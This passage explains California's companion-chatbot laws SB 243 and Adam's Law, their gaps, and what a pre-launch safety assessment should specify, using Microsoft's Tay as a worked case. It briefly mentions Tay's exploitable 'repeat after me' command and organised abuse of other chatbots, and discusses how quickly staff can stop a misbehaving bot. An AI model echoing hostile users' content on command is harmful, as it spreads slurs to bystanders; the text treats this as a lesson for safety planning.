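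The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Customer service bots, characters in video games that talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants are exempt. The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the companion platform available to people in California:

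- If a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human, the operator must clearly say that it is artificial.
- The operator may not let the bot talk to users without a published procedure for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service.
- When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the user is talking to an AI, give a reminder to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.
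- The operator must warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.
- From 1 July 2027, the operator must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its procedures and how many crisis referrals it made.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law regulates the operator, so it covers the finished product as people use it, and it applies equally whether a company built its own model or licensed one. But it does not require tests before release, and it has no rule on racist or otherwise offensive replies. Microsoft could have complied fully and Tay could still have posted the same tweets. An earlier version of the bill required outside audits. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers replaced the audits with reports by the operators, and the bill lost some support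 as a result.

The annual reports will be hard to interpret. A company might make 10,000 referrals because 1% of its million users were in distress, or because its program detected only a few of the distressed people among 100 million users. The law limits the reports to a list of items that does not include the number of users. A rise in referrals could mean more people in crisis, better detection or more false alarms.

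California has since passed a stricter law for children, Adam's Law, named after a Californian teenager, Adam Raine, who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the law. From July 2027, operators that admit children must assess the risks before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. They must also limit children to one hour per session and two hours per day unless a parent changes the settings.

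The law, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires the assessment to cover the chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation". An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must justify doing so, which should discourage companies from treating a test score as proof of safety. But the law defines a "substantial modification" as an update that materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it does it, so a company that moved an unchanged bot from private chats to a public platform might not have to assess it again. China's 2026 rules, by contrast, require another assessment when user numbers pass certain thresholds.

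The change of laws may also leave a temporary gap. Adam's Law removes SB 243's special duties for known minors. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). For those six months, California law seems to require neither the three-hour reminder nor the new time limits, although SB 243's rules on suicide and on disclosing that a bot is artificial still apply.

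### What an assessment should specify

A useful safety assessment names a deployment environment as well as a program. For Tay, most of the information was available before launch.

| Item | What to specify | Tay on Twitter, March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model, instructions, stored replies, filters and commands | A list of commands would have included "repeat after me" |
| Users | Languages, ages and how people get access | Anyone on Twitter, not only Americans aged 18 to 24 |
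| Hostile messages | The expected share, the evidence for it, and a plan for an organised attack | Abuse of XiaoIce, Rinna and Mitsuku; pranks on other companies' bots |
| Exposure | Who sees the replies, and whether other people's posts can influence them | Public replies with no upper limit on viewers |
| Harm | Which replies count as bad, who decides, and who else they could hurt | Slurs, and insults to people such as Zoe Quinn who never used the bot |
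| False refusals | How many are acceptable, and for which groups of users | Whether people could discuss race without a canned answer |
| Operators | Who is watching, who can stop the bot, and how quickly | Staff able to stop it within minutes, including at night |
| Limits | Changes that require a new assessment | A new platform, language or command, or a much larger audience |

The row on operators should contain a number. In the invented public setting, if a bot sends 100 replies a minute, people see its offensive replies about 504 times a minute. A company willing to accept 5,000 such views has about ten minutes to notice the problem and stop the bot. If it can't find staff who can react that fast, it can slow the bot down or launch it in private chats first.

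Developers should also publish separate rates of bad replies to hostile and ordinary messages, along with some of the test messages. Someone planning to release the bot in another country could then estimate the share of hostile users there, add local tests and calculate a new overall rate.

The limits of a safety assessment matter most when a launch goes well, because the company is then tempted to expand. In December 2016, Microsoft could have stated that it had assessed Zo for invited users on Kik, in English. Microsoft widened access within about a week, so that assessment would have been out of date.
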